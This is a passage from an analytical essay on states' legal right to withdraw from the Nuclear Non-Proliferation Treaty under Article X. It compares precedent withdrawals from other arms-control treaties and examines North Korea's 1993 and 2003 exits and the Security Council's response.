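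Lawyers disagree about whether NPT parties can use the general rules in Articles 60 and 62. Den Dekker and Coppen think that a specific exit clause takes priority over these rules. Joyner and Marco Roscini, in a joint work that Evans cites, think the rules still apply where they do not contradict the clause, and Ronzitti also thought that they still apply. The dispute has limited practical importance, because a state that could prove a material breach by another party would have little trouble withdrawing under Article X. But a state that relied on the general rules might claim that it did not have to give the Security Council the statement that Article X requires.

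Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it but remains responsible for earlier breaches. Building a bomb after withdrawing therefore violates Article II of the NPT only if the withdrawal was invalid. In 2015, 39 governments told the NPT Review Conference that a state's promises to its nuclear suppliers about peaceful use also continue after withdrawal.

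### Refusing a withdrawal and responding to one

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can respond to a threat to the peace, whatever a state's reasons for withdrawing and whether or not the state is still a party to the treaty. People often confuse this with a power to refuse withdrawals, which would let the Council rule that a state's reasons fell short and that the state was therefore still a party.

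The case for a power to refuse withdrawal depends on a disputed reading of Article X, and even people who want withdrawal to carry heavier consequences have rejected it. Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea announced its exit, and later proposed ways to deter other states from following. Ford reports that Goldschmidt nevertheless thought it impossible to deny a state the right to leave.

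Nobody seriously disputes the Security Council's power under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council has determined under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, it can order a state to admit inspectors and not to build nuclear weapons, and it can enforce the order with sanctions or military force. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that this power does not expire when the three-month notice period ends.

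The quality of a state's reasons does not determine whether its exit threatens the peace. A country with excellent reasons for leaving may still pose a serious threat if it then races its neighbour to build a bomb. A small state with no reactors might leave in protest at slow disarmament, on grounds most governments reject, and endanger nobody.

In 2005, Horn wanted the Security Council to meet promptly, discuss the events that a withdrawing state cited, and look for remedies short of withdrawal. She did not suggest that the Council could reject the notice, but she said it might have to take "very stringent measures" if the withdrawal went ahead and the Council found a threat to the peace.

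The distinction is less clear when the Council makes demands about membership itself. In 2009, after a North Korean nuclear test, it demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal. Evans considers the objection that the Council exceeds its authority if it tells a state to rejoin a treaty that the state left lawfully, but he finds the opposing argument persuasive in this case because North Korea had openly admitted to a weapons programme. The Council can avoid the problem by ordering the conduct it wants, such as inspections, without ruling on whether the state is still a party.

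A state can withdraw without a vote in the Security Council, but the Council needs nine votes and no veto to respond under Chapter VII. A veto therefore always favours the departing state, because it blocks the response. If the negotiators had required the Council to approve each withdrawal, a single veto would have kept the state in the treaty.

A permanent member could veto Council action against its own withdrawal or a friendly state's. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, China stopped the Council from requiring North Korea to keep complying with the treaty in 2003. A veto cannot prevent discussion, since the Council needs only nine votes to put a matter on its agenda. The withdrawing state might then have to defend its reasons in public, but it could still leave.

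When the Security Council is deadlocked, each government decides for itself whether to treat the withdrawing state as a party to the treaty, and governments can disagree for decades. The *Editorial Preface* (April 2026) to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' briefing book on the treaty still described North Korea's withdrawal as "legally contested".

The parties could try to agree on an interpretation at a Review Conference, but even a consensus document might not settle the legal question. Joyner has argued that such documents can be agreements on what the treaty means. Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the 2000 conference, replied in "Misinterpreting the NPT" (*Arms Control Today*) that they are political commitments without legal force.

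### Two notices compared

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state discovers a secret weapons programme in a neighbouring country that is also a party to the NPT. It sends every party and the Security Council a notice describing the evidence, then waits three months.

Joyner would consider this withdrawal valid if the state sincerely believes that the programme jeopardizes its supreme interests. In his view, others may say that the intelligence is wrong, but they cannot overrule the decision. Aust would also want facts to support the claim, so the strength of the evidence would matter more. Bunn and Timerbaev would probably accept the state's reasons, since a violation by another party is the ground for withdrawal that American officials mentioned most often during the negotiations.

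Bunn and Timerbaev might not let a state withdraw immediately even if it had good reasons. A race between two neighbours to build bombs would threaten the peace, so the Security Council could tell the withdrawing state to wait while inspectors examined its neighbour. Joyner would deny that the Council could suspend the right to withdraw. But even he would have to accept that the Council could use Chapter VII of the UN Charter to forbid the state to build a weapon after it left, if no permanent member vetoed the decision.

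Suppose instead that the same state does not object to its neighbour's nuclear activities. A rival has cut off its trade in food, oil and machinery, and the state gives this embargo as its reason for leaving the treaty. The embargo is real and may well endanger the country's survival, but it has no obvious link to the treaty.

On Joyner's reading, the state decides whether the link exists, and its withdrawal takes effect. The state must still believe that the link exists, and that belief would be hard to credit if its notice did not explain the link. Under Ronzitti's and Aust's approach, other governments could call the embargo a pretext, especially if the state had already begun secret weapons work. They would have a good legal argument, but they might not be able to get a ruling on it.

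Bunn and Timerbaev would probably reject a food embargo outright as a reason for withdrawal. They thought a military exercise by the United States and South Korea was unrelated to the treaty's subject matter because it did not involve nuclear weapons, and a food embargo is even further from that subject. But the Security Council could act only if it found a threat to the peace, which would be hard to justify if the state had no means of making a bomb. Even if the state did have the means, any permanent member could veto action against it.

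The answer changes if the embargo covers reactor fuel and nuclear equipment. Joyner has argued elsewhere that peaceful nuclear energy is one of the treaty's three equal purposes, along with non-proliferation and disarmament. If so, a nuclear embargo relates directly to the treaty's subject matter. Wulf thinks the treaty's primary purpose is non-proliferation and suppliers may attach conditions to nuclear trade. He was not writing about Article X, but his view would make the same embargo a weaker reason to leave, particularly if suppliers had imposed it because the state was breaking its safeguards agreement.

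## How have states used the same words to leave other treaties?

Since 2001 the United States has left two arms control treaties, and Russia one, under clauses that, like Article X.1, require a state to decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. All three withdrawals took effect on schedule, even where other governments rejected the reasons. Five European states have since left the landmine convention, whose withdrawal clause has no such requirement.

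| Treaty | Leaver | Notice | Effect | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | End of the Soviet Union, new threats from third parties |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | United States | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Russian breach |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Russia | 9 June 2023 | 7 November 2023 | NATO enlargement, alleged evasion of the limits |
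| Landmine convention (1997) | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Military threat from Russia |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Military threat from Russia |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Poland | August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Military threat from Russia |

### Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the defences that Washington and Moscow could build against long-range missiles. A party had to give six months' notice before leaving and state the extraordinary events behind its decision, as the Arms Control Association explains.

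In its notice, printed in the State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001), the United States did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. It said that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991 and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It also said that various states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had recently shown they were ready to use them against Americans, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. The United States gave this notice three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

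Both grounds had weaknesses. The Soviet collapse was ten years old, and Evans reports the legal scholar Penney's view that a state cannot in good faith cite an event after so long. The Americans had themselves proposed in 1963 that a party should have to act within 120 days of an event, a rule that would have prevented them from citing the Soviet collapse.

The newer threats were recent enough, but Christer Ahlström, a Swedish arms control specialist, found them vague. He also doubted that the spread of weapons of mass destruction fell within the subject matter of a treaty about missile defences. Evans answers that defences exist to stop missiles, so new missiles must be relevant. This argument is persuasive for states building long-range missiles, but less so for terrorist groups, which had none.

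Much of the danger the United States cited also lay in the future. It declared that states "developing" missiles and groups "seeking" weapons already jeopardized its supreme interests. Its notice is therefore the closest precedent for a government that fears what a rival could do with a lead in AI.

The United States also wanted to build missile defences that the treaty banned. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said the treaty made it harder to develop defences against terrorists and "rogue" states.

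Russia reacted mildly. Vladimir Putin called the decision mistaken but acknowledged that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances, in a statement that Russia's UN ambassador sent to the Secretary-General (Lavrov (2001), in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). He did not dispute that such circumstances existed. He said the withdrawal did not threaten Russia's security because Russia could already overcome missile defences. He asked for a binding agreement to cut each side's arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed a treaty with a range of 1,700 to 2,200.

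Russia formally retaliated by abandoning START II, a nuclear reductions treaty that had never entered into force. According to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), the Russian parliament's ratification bill of April 2000 had already named an American exit from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave START II. The NPT's negotiators had declined to define such events in advance, but a single party can apparently do so for itself.

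Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, concluded that the United States had suffered no negative consequences from leaving the ABM Treaty, and feared that this would make withdrawal clauses easier to use. The longer-term damage is harder to measure, but in 2023 Russian diplomats still named the ABM Treaty first when listing the agreements they accused the West of destroying.

### The INF Treaty and the Russian missile

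The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its exit clause also required six months' notice. This time the United States cited a specific violation, Russia's 9M729 cruise missile. In *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019*, Pompeo (2019) wrote that the United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and spent six years trying to bring Russia back into compliance.

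In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave notice under the treaty's exit clause and invoked the customary rule on material breach to suspend its own obligations immediately (Galbraith 2019, *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

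After the suspension, the six-month wait no longer restrained the United States. A non-nuclear-weapon state that discovered a neighbour's secret bomb programme might try the same under the NPT, giving notice under Article X while claiming that the breach released it from its duties immediately. Its case would be harder to make because the law allows suspension of a treaty with many parties, such as the NPT, only on narrower grounds.

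The United States still used the six-month notice period as an ultimatum. The State Department said the treaty would end unless Russia eliminated all its 9M729 missiles, launchers and associated equipment in that time. Russia denied any violation, accused the United States of wanting to build up its own missiles, and suspended the treaty the same day.

There is some evidence for the Russian suspicion. Donald Trump had also complained that the treaty did not bind China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. Less than three weeks after the exit, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range of more than 500 kilometres. Evans thinks this partly justified Russian and Chinese doubts about American good faith. But the quick test does not show that the accusation against Russia was false, because a government can have a valid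 ground for leaving a treaty and also be glad to leave.

America's allies accepted its ground for withdrawal. European governments had reportedly been dismayed when Trump announced the plan to withdraw in October 2018, but after months of consultation NATO gave its full support. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called the treaty's collapse unavoidable after years of Russian violations. She also complained, Galbraith records, that the Americans and Russians had cancelled a treaty designed for Europe, "and we are left sitting there". European countries bore much of the risk because they would be within range of any new Russian missiles, and Putin endorsed the development of one on the day the United States gave notice.

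### Russia and conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set equal limits on the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. States destroyed more than 72,000 pieces of equipment under it. Article XIX of the treaty allows a state to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests (Interfax, 2023), which is also the wording of Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

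Russia gave 150 days' notice. Gavrilov (2023), in *Sending notes verbales in connection with Russia's denunciation of the Treaty*, listed its reasons:

- New members had joined NATO without joining the CFE Treaty or moving to the Western group within it, and older members had stationed arms on their territory.
- NATO members had not ratified a 1999 agreement updating the treaty, despite a political commitment to do so.
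- Some parties had acted against the treaty's aims, particularly by transferring conventional arms.

Most of these complaints were years old. Russia had helped to cause the second, because NATO governments had withheld ratification over Russian troops in Moldova and Georgia (Rosa Hernández, *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, 2023). Unlike the general rule on changed circumstances, the supreme-interests clause does not expressly stop a state from relying on a situation that its own breach caused.

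Russia also cited a recent event, calling Finland's entry into NATO, and Sweden's pending entry, the "last straw". The Russian original of its notice refers to "exceptional circumstances", while the English translation that Russia attached uses "extraordinary events". The Russian and English texts of the NPT differ in the same way.

Unlike the NPT, the CFE Treaty requires the depositary to call a conference of all the parties within 21 days of a party's notice of withdrawal. Britain and the United States had proposed something similar for the 1963 test ban treaty. The CFE parties met in June 2023 and Russia presented its case, then left on the date it had announced.

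A senior American official told Rosa Hernández that Russia's arguments were "not credible", but added that the withdrawal made no practical difference. Russia had suspended the treaty in 2007, and in 2011 the United States had stopped carrying out some of its obligations towards Russia. The Kremlin called the treaty "already dead", according to The Moscow Times (2023).

NATO condemned Russia's withdrawal, and its members announced that they would suspend the treaty because they would not keep complying while Russia did not (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023). Zhdanova replied that NATO had condemned Russia's suspension in 2007 on the ground that the treaty did not provide for one (*On the reaction of Western States to Russia's withdrawal from the Treaty*, 2023). NATO was inconsistent, but it was now responding to a completed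 exit, whereas in 2007 the other parties were still applying the treaty.

Russia gave up little by leaving, since it had taken no real part for years. The remaining 29 parties lost more, because they had still been exchanging information and inspecting one another's forces. Nearly all of them had suspended the treaty by the end of 2025.

### Breach and changed environment as grounds

A state that alleges a breach must say who broke which obligation and how, so that others can check the facts and the accused state can correct the breach. The United States told Russia which missiles it had to destroy to save the INF Treaty. When the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, it cited the end of the Soviet Union and missile building by other states, neither of which Russia could change.

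During a notice period, other governments can more easily persuade a state to stay if someone can remedy its complaint. If its complaint is that the world has changed, they can offer compensation or new guarantees, but otherwise they can only prepare for it to leave.

A breach is obviously linked to the treaty's subject matter, whereas a state that cites a changed environment has to argue for that link. But such a state doesn't have to accuse its treaty partner of anything. The United States praised its relationship with Russia in its notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and this probably made it easier for Putin to respond with restraint.

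These withdrawals took effect whichever ground the state cited. The choice mattered politically, because NATO governments could defend the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty to their voters as a response to Russian cheating. Russia cited both grounds in its CFE notice but persuaded none of the NATO governments it accused.

### The landmine convention

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. Under Article 20, any party may withdraw and must explain why, but it does not have to cite extraordinary events or a threat to its supreme interests. It sends notice to the other parties, the depositary and the UN Security Council. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice or, if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, when the conflict ends.

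The departing states gave substantial reasons anyway. Estonia's notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), cited "exceptional circumstances" and an existential threat from Russia. Latvia argued that no alternative could replace mines in its defences, as the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) records. Lithuania made the most detailed military case. According to the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), it wanted mines to slow invading forces and wear down their discipline, and it pointed out that Russia, which never joined the convention, had used mines widely in Ukraine, a party to the convention.

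These explanations are more specific than the one the United States gave in 2001, even though the ABM Treaty set a stricter test. Governments seem to tailor their explanations more to the audience they need to persuade than to what the clause requires. However, the five cases are not independent, since all five states are NATO members that fear the same neighbour.

Tomiko Ichikawa, the Japanese diplomat then presiding over the Ottawa Treaty's meetings, expressed "deep regret" at the first withdrawals in the treaty's history (*Statement by the 22MSP President*, Ichikawa 2025). Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the last of these, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick 2026) reports that by October Finland was moving to restart production and planned to make a million mines.

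Ukraine could not leave in this way because it was at war. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) shows that it instead announced it was suspending the convention from 17 July 2025, citing the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the convention allows no such suspension. The wartime rule therefore kept Ukraine formally in the convention but did not secure its compliance. Article X of the NPT has no wartime delay, so a party under attack could leave three months after giving notice.

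### Limits of the comparison

The ABM and INF treaties were essentially two-party agreements, although other former Soviet republics also became parties. When the United States withdrew, Russia was freed from the limits too. Evans suggests that Russia accepted the end of the INF Treaty partly because it no longer served Russian interests. The CFE Treaty had 30 parties, but its limits were based on a balance between two blocs. If one state leaves the NPT, however, the others remain bound, and its neighbours have strong reasons to object.

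The three exits under the supreme-interests clause also involved only great powers. The United States and Russia already had nuclear weapons and can veto any Security Council measure against them. A non-nuclear-weapon state that left the NPT might be about to build its first bomb, and most such states would have no veto.

None of those three treaties required notice to the Security Council, so the Council's inaction shows little about how it would treat a notice under Article X. The landmine convention did require notice, and the withdrawals from it still took effect on time, but mines threaten international peace much less than a new nuclear arsenal would.

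Russia's silence about the American reasons in 2001 also does not settle what the NPT means. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice counts towards a treaty's interpretation if it concerns that treaty and shows that its parties agree on its meaning. Practice under the ABM Treaty therefore supports at most an argument by analogy. That argument would still be awkward for the United States, because a government leaving the NPT over a growing danger from third parties could quote the American notice in its own defence.

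## How did North Korea leave, and did its exit count?

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, and declared in January 2003 that its exit was complete. It gave far too little notice the second time, and its stated reasons were weak. Other governments mostly treated it as having left in April 2003, but the treaty's parties have never ruled on whether it had left. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

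### The plutonium discrepancy

North Korea joined the NPT reluctantly on 12 December 1985. The Soviet Union had made membership a condition of nuclear research assistance that North Korea wanted, according to du Preez and Potter's *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003). North Korea then delayed its safeguards agreement, which entered into force only on 10 April 1992. By then it had been running a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, for about six years. It had also nearly finished a plant there for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) and other IAEA reports.

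In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, which inspectors began to check. North Korea said it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, and showed the inspectors the plutonium and the leftover waste. If both came from that one batch of fuel, their compositions should have matched each other and the record of the fuel's time in the reactor. By July the inspectors had found discrepancies. In January 1993 senior agency officials told the North Koreans that they could not rule out undeclared plutonium, in "grams or kilograms", according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The amount mattered because a few kilograms are enough for a bomb, while a few grams could come from a laboratory experiment.

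North Korea's explanation, recorded in a document for the treaty's 1995 conference (United Nations, 1995), was that its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank and that the agency might have miscalculated. The agency could have tested this by sampling the waste at two suspected storage sites. Its officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control, but they later learned that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused to let them back in, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using intelligence from a third party.

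The safeguards agreement allowed the agency to request a special inspection, which went beyond its routine access, if a state's own information was inadequate. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, requested one on 9 February 1993. The Board of Governors backed him on 25 February and told him to report again within a month.

### The notice of March 1993

On 12 March North Korea notified the other parties and the Security Council that it was withdrawing, and gave two main reasons. The first was that the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a joint military exercise they had suspended before the inspections started. North Korea called the exercise a rehearsal for nuclear war. Its second reason was that the IAEA was demanding access to its military sites based on intelligence "fabricated by the United States". It also alleged that American nuclear weapons were still in South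 Korea, although Washington had announced their complete removal.

At the end of the notice, North Korea said its position would not change until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the agency's staff became impartial again.

Blix replied the same day that the safeguards agreement would stay in force until the withdrawal took effect. North Korea refused to admit inspectors anyway. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The three depositary governments publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter.

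On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations website. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its safeguards agreement, but did not order it to do either. Bunn and Rhinelander write that most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but Chinese opposition reduced the text to a request. The Council responded before the notice period ended, but did not declare the notice invalid, which fits the view that the Council can review a withdrawal but cannot refuse one.

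American and North Korean officials began talks in New York on 2 June. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, they issued the text reproduced in PA-X's *Joint Statement of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1993). The two governments agreed to principles that included assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons, and the "impartial application of fullscope safeguards". These principles addressed North Korea's complaints about Team Spirit and the inspectors. North Korea had "decided unilaterally to suspend as long as it considers necessary the effectuation of its ...".

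In 1993 ten days of talks were enough to stop the withdrawal, which was roughly the effect that the American negotiators had wanted from the notice rules in 1965. Former president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea in June 1994, a year after the suspension, according to the IAEA fact sheet. Bunn and Timerbaev place his visit before the suspension. They write that the Clinton administration was discussing the use of force in 1993 when Carter telephoned from North Korea to say that its leader, Kim Il Sung, would negotiate, and that the suspension followed. Bunn and Rhinelander give the same order of events.

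### From the freeze to the second announcement

The suspension did not bring back normal inspections. North Korea let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals, but not carry out the full checks the agency wanted. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from the Yongbyon reactor in a way that kept the agency from working out how long the fuel had been there, and so whether earlier fuel had gone missing. The Board cut off most technical assistance on 10 June. Three days later North Korea resigned from the IAEA, which did not affect its membership of the NPT. The agency held that the safeguards agreement still bound North Korea. North Korea answered that it was in a special position and no longer had to allow inspections.

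Carter's visit that month calmed this second crisis and led to the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. Under the agreement, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme. The United States would arrange for two power reactors less suited to making bomb material and supply heavy fuel oil until they were ready. Washington also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. According to du Preez and Potter, North Korea agreed to remain a party to the NPT.

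IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze, but 17 rounds of technical talks never settled the question of the missing plutonium. The Agreed Framework did not require North Korea to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until just before the key nuclear parts for the new reactors arrived. By 2002 the builders expected to deliver the first of those parts in mid-2005.

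The arrangement collapsed before then. On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied having admitted this. The consortium building the reactors stopped the oil deliveries from December, and on 12 December North Korea said it would lift the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. The expulsion came two weeks before the withdrawal announcement, not after it as Bunn and Rhinelander write. In the agency's view, North Korea was therefore still a party with a safeguards agreement in force when it expelled the inspectors.

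On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal from the NPT", in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. It called its 1993 suspension of withdrawal a moratorium, which it said it was ending because the United States had broken the promises made in return. It also declared itself free of its safeguards agreement. It said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons and that its nuclear activities "at this stage" would be peaceful.

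### One day's notice

North Korea sent letters to the Security Council and the other parties to the treaty, as Article X requires. The procedural dispute is about timing. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it needed only one more day because the rest of the period had already run in 1993. North Korea's UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, gave 11 January as the date of exit, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003).

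Bunn and Timerbaev say that North Korea suspended its withdrawal after 89 days, which assumes that the three-month notice period was 90 days long. But 91 days passed between the notice on 12 March 1993 and the suspension on 11 June. The three months would have ended on 12 June, so one day was left on either count. If the notice period had been 90 days, it would have expired on 10 June, and North Korea would have left the treaty before suspending its withdrawal.

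There was an argument that those days of notice still counted ten years later. Article X does not forbid a state from suspending its notice. The United States had also endorsed a statement that North Korea was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary, and North Korea could reasonably say that nobody had told it the notice period would start again from the beginning.

The case against North Korea's method is stronger. A state owes notice to every other party, so Washington could not have waived it on behalf of the rest. Several countries that joined the treaty after June 1993, including Ukraine, Argentina and Brazil, had never received the first notice. The waiting period exists so that other governments can respond to the events a state complains of, and they cannot do that in a day. If the method were valid, any party could give notice, suspend it on the last day, and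 keep the right to leave overnight indefinitely.

North Korea's conduct in between also counts against it. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear organisation, Western lawyers considered North Korea still a member after the suspension, whereas North Korea maintained that it had left and was only delaying the effect of its departure to allow talks. That position is hard to reconcile with its 1994 undertaking to remain a party. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but does not mention suspending one. The simplest reading is that North Korea had given up its first notice by 1994 at the latest and needed a new one.

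### Does time cure a short notice?

If the announcement of January 2003 was a new notice, it gave one day instead of three months. But North Korea did not change its mind during the next three months, or in the years since. Two weeks after the announcement, the American law professor Frederic Kirgis pointed out in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003) that the treaty phrases the three months' notice as a promise, not as a condition that must be met before a withdrawal can take effect. A state that breaks the promise might therefore still leave at once and owe reparation, as Asada later argued. Alternatively, its withdrawal might take effect after three months, whatever the state wanted. Kirgis was not certain of either answer.

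Officials preferred the later date, 10 April. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said on the day of the announcement that a decision to withdraw could take effect only after three months. In the week before the period ended, du Preez and Potter wrote that 10 April was generally held to be the date of exit, though neither the depositaries nor any other party had issued a statement saying so. USINFO (2003), a US government news service, also gave 10 April as the day the withdrawal became official.

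It is sensible to treat North Korea's short notice as taking effect after the full three months, on 10 April. The other parties then got the notice they were entitled to, even if North Korea did not mean to give it. North Korea also gained no benefit from the defect, because the treaty still applied to it until that date, and its refusal to allow inspections in that period was therefore a breach. Article X does not make good behaviour a condition of leaving, and a state that violates a treaty during its notice period is answerable for the violation. This answers the objection that North Korea, which had expelled the inspectors beforehand and restarted its reactor, did not behave as a party during those months.

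Bunn and Timerbaev accept that far more than three months had passed by the time they wrote in 2005, which can make up for insufficient notice. They instead base their case against the withdrawal on North Korea's reasons, which waiting cannot improve.

| View of the withdrawal | Date of exit | Was the 2006 test a breach of Article II? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea could resume its 1993 notice, or leave at once despite the short notice | January 2003 | No |
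| The January 2003 announcement took effect after three months | 10 April 2003 | No |
| The notice or the reasons were invalid | Never | Yes |

### The reasons

North Korea wanted to count the time that had run under its 1993 notice while citing new grievances in its 2003 letter. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that if it was completing the 1993 notice, it had to rely on the reasons given in that notice. The 2003 letter also complained that President George W. Bush had included North Korea in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike. To leave on those grounds, North Korea had to give a new three months' notice.

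Bunn and Timerbaev find the reasons North Korea gave in 1993 inadequate. They write that Team Spirit was neither extraordinary nor related to non-proliferation, because it was one of many military exercises in South Korea and involved no nuclear weapons. They also consider the inspectors' alleged bias unrelated to the treaty's subject matter.

They are right about the result, but the argument about subject matter is hasty. Inspections are the whole point of Article III, so it is hard to see how a complaint about them could be unrelated to the treaty. The better answer is that the demand was not an extraordinary event. North Korea had accepted special inspections in its safeguards agreement, which entered into force less than a year before Blix asked for one, and he asked because of discrepancies in North Korea's own declaration. It was also not clear that an inspection threatened the country's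 survival. Blix had told North Korea that the agency had no interest in the military, non-nuclear side of the sites, and a week after the notice he offered to discuss ways of easing its security concerns. North Korea turned down the offer, which also makes it hard to believe that it acted in good faith.

The Team Spirit exercise is a closer case. North Korea called it a nuclear threat against a non-nuclear-weapon state and said it had joined the treaty to be rid of such threats. Its state news agency, KCNA (2003), repeated the point when defending the withdrawal. If the treaty's subject matter is wide enough to cover the end of NATO, as Rusk's 1968 testimony implies, it probably also covers a nuclear threat against a party. But the exercise was recurring, and resuming it after a pause of about a year was hardly extraordinary. By 2003, the 1993 exercise was also ten years old.

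The 2003 grievances were more serious. The American government had promised North Korea assurances against nuclear attack, then publicly named it as an enemy and adopted a policy of striking some enemies first. That would be enough to justify withdrawal under the permissive reading of the clause, and Kirgis wrote that the legal question was not whether the allegations were objectively true.

Christopher Ford doubts that the danger was real. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, he argues that North Korea had for decades deterred an American invasion by threatening Seoul with conventional, chemical and biological weapons. That is a fair point about invasion, but this deterrent might have looked less dependable in early 2003, when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. Ahlström found none of North Korea's arguments persuasive and stressed that it had broken the treaty before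 invoking the exit clause.

North Korea weakened its case by denying that it wanted a bomb. When a reporter asked Pak why a country with purely peaceful plans needed to leave, he could only repeat that American nuclear threats had driven it out. Leaving the NPT helps protect a state from attack only if the state then builds a weapon or wants others to fear that it will. If North Korea had openly said it needed a deterrent, it would have linked its exit to its supreme interests much more convincingly, but it would also have presented the Security Council with an obvious threat to the peace.

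North Korea could have made a respectable claim to have left the treaty in 2003 if it had given new notice, waited three months and been honest about its intentions. Its actual exit counts only on the view that a state is the sole judge of its reasons for leaving. Even on that view, the exit either took effect on 10 April or took effect immediately, in breach of the notice rule.

### Why the Security Council did not act in 2003

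The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February 2003 for failing to comply with its safeguards agreement. The Council discussed the matter behind closed doors on 9 April, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. Its president told reporters that members had expressed concern and would follow developments. The Council adopted no resolution and could not even agree on a statement.

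China and Russia had announced their opposition beforehand. A Chinese spokesman said it was "not appropriate" for the Council to be involved, VOA reported. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's UN ambassador, said condemnations would not help and that only direct talks between Washington and Pyongyang could produce a result, according to RFE/RL (2003). Both countries could veto a resolution, and a formal Council statement needs the agreement of every member.

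China and Russia said they worried that pressure would make the crisis worse. Ford is less generous, arguing that they tolerate proliferation when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies. Both explanations may be true of China, which had reason to fear a war on its border and to inconvenience a rival. But China did more than protect North Korea. From April 2003 it hosted negotiations, which later included both Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia.

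The threat of a veto only partly explains why the Council did not act, because the United States did not push very hard. RFE/RL reported that American officials wanted a statement condemning the withdrawal, but du Preez and Potter judged that the United States did not press the Council to act after getting the issue onto the agenda. American troops were then entering Baghdad, and the Council was bitterly split over the war. Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT and which some reports linked to North Korea's missile and enrichment work, was also a member that year. North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and its artillery near Seoul made that threat hard to dismiss.

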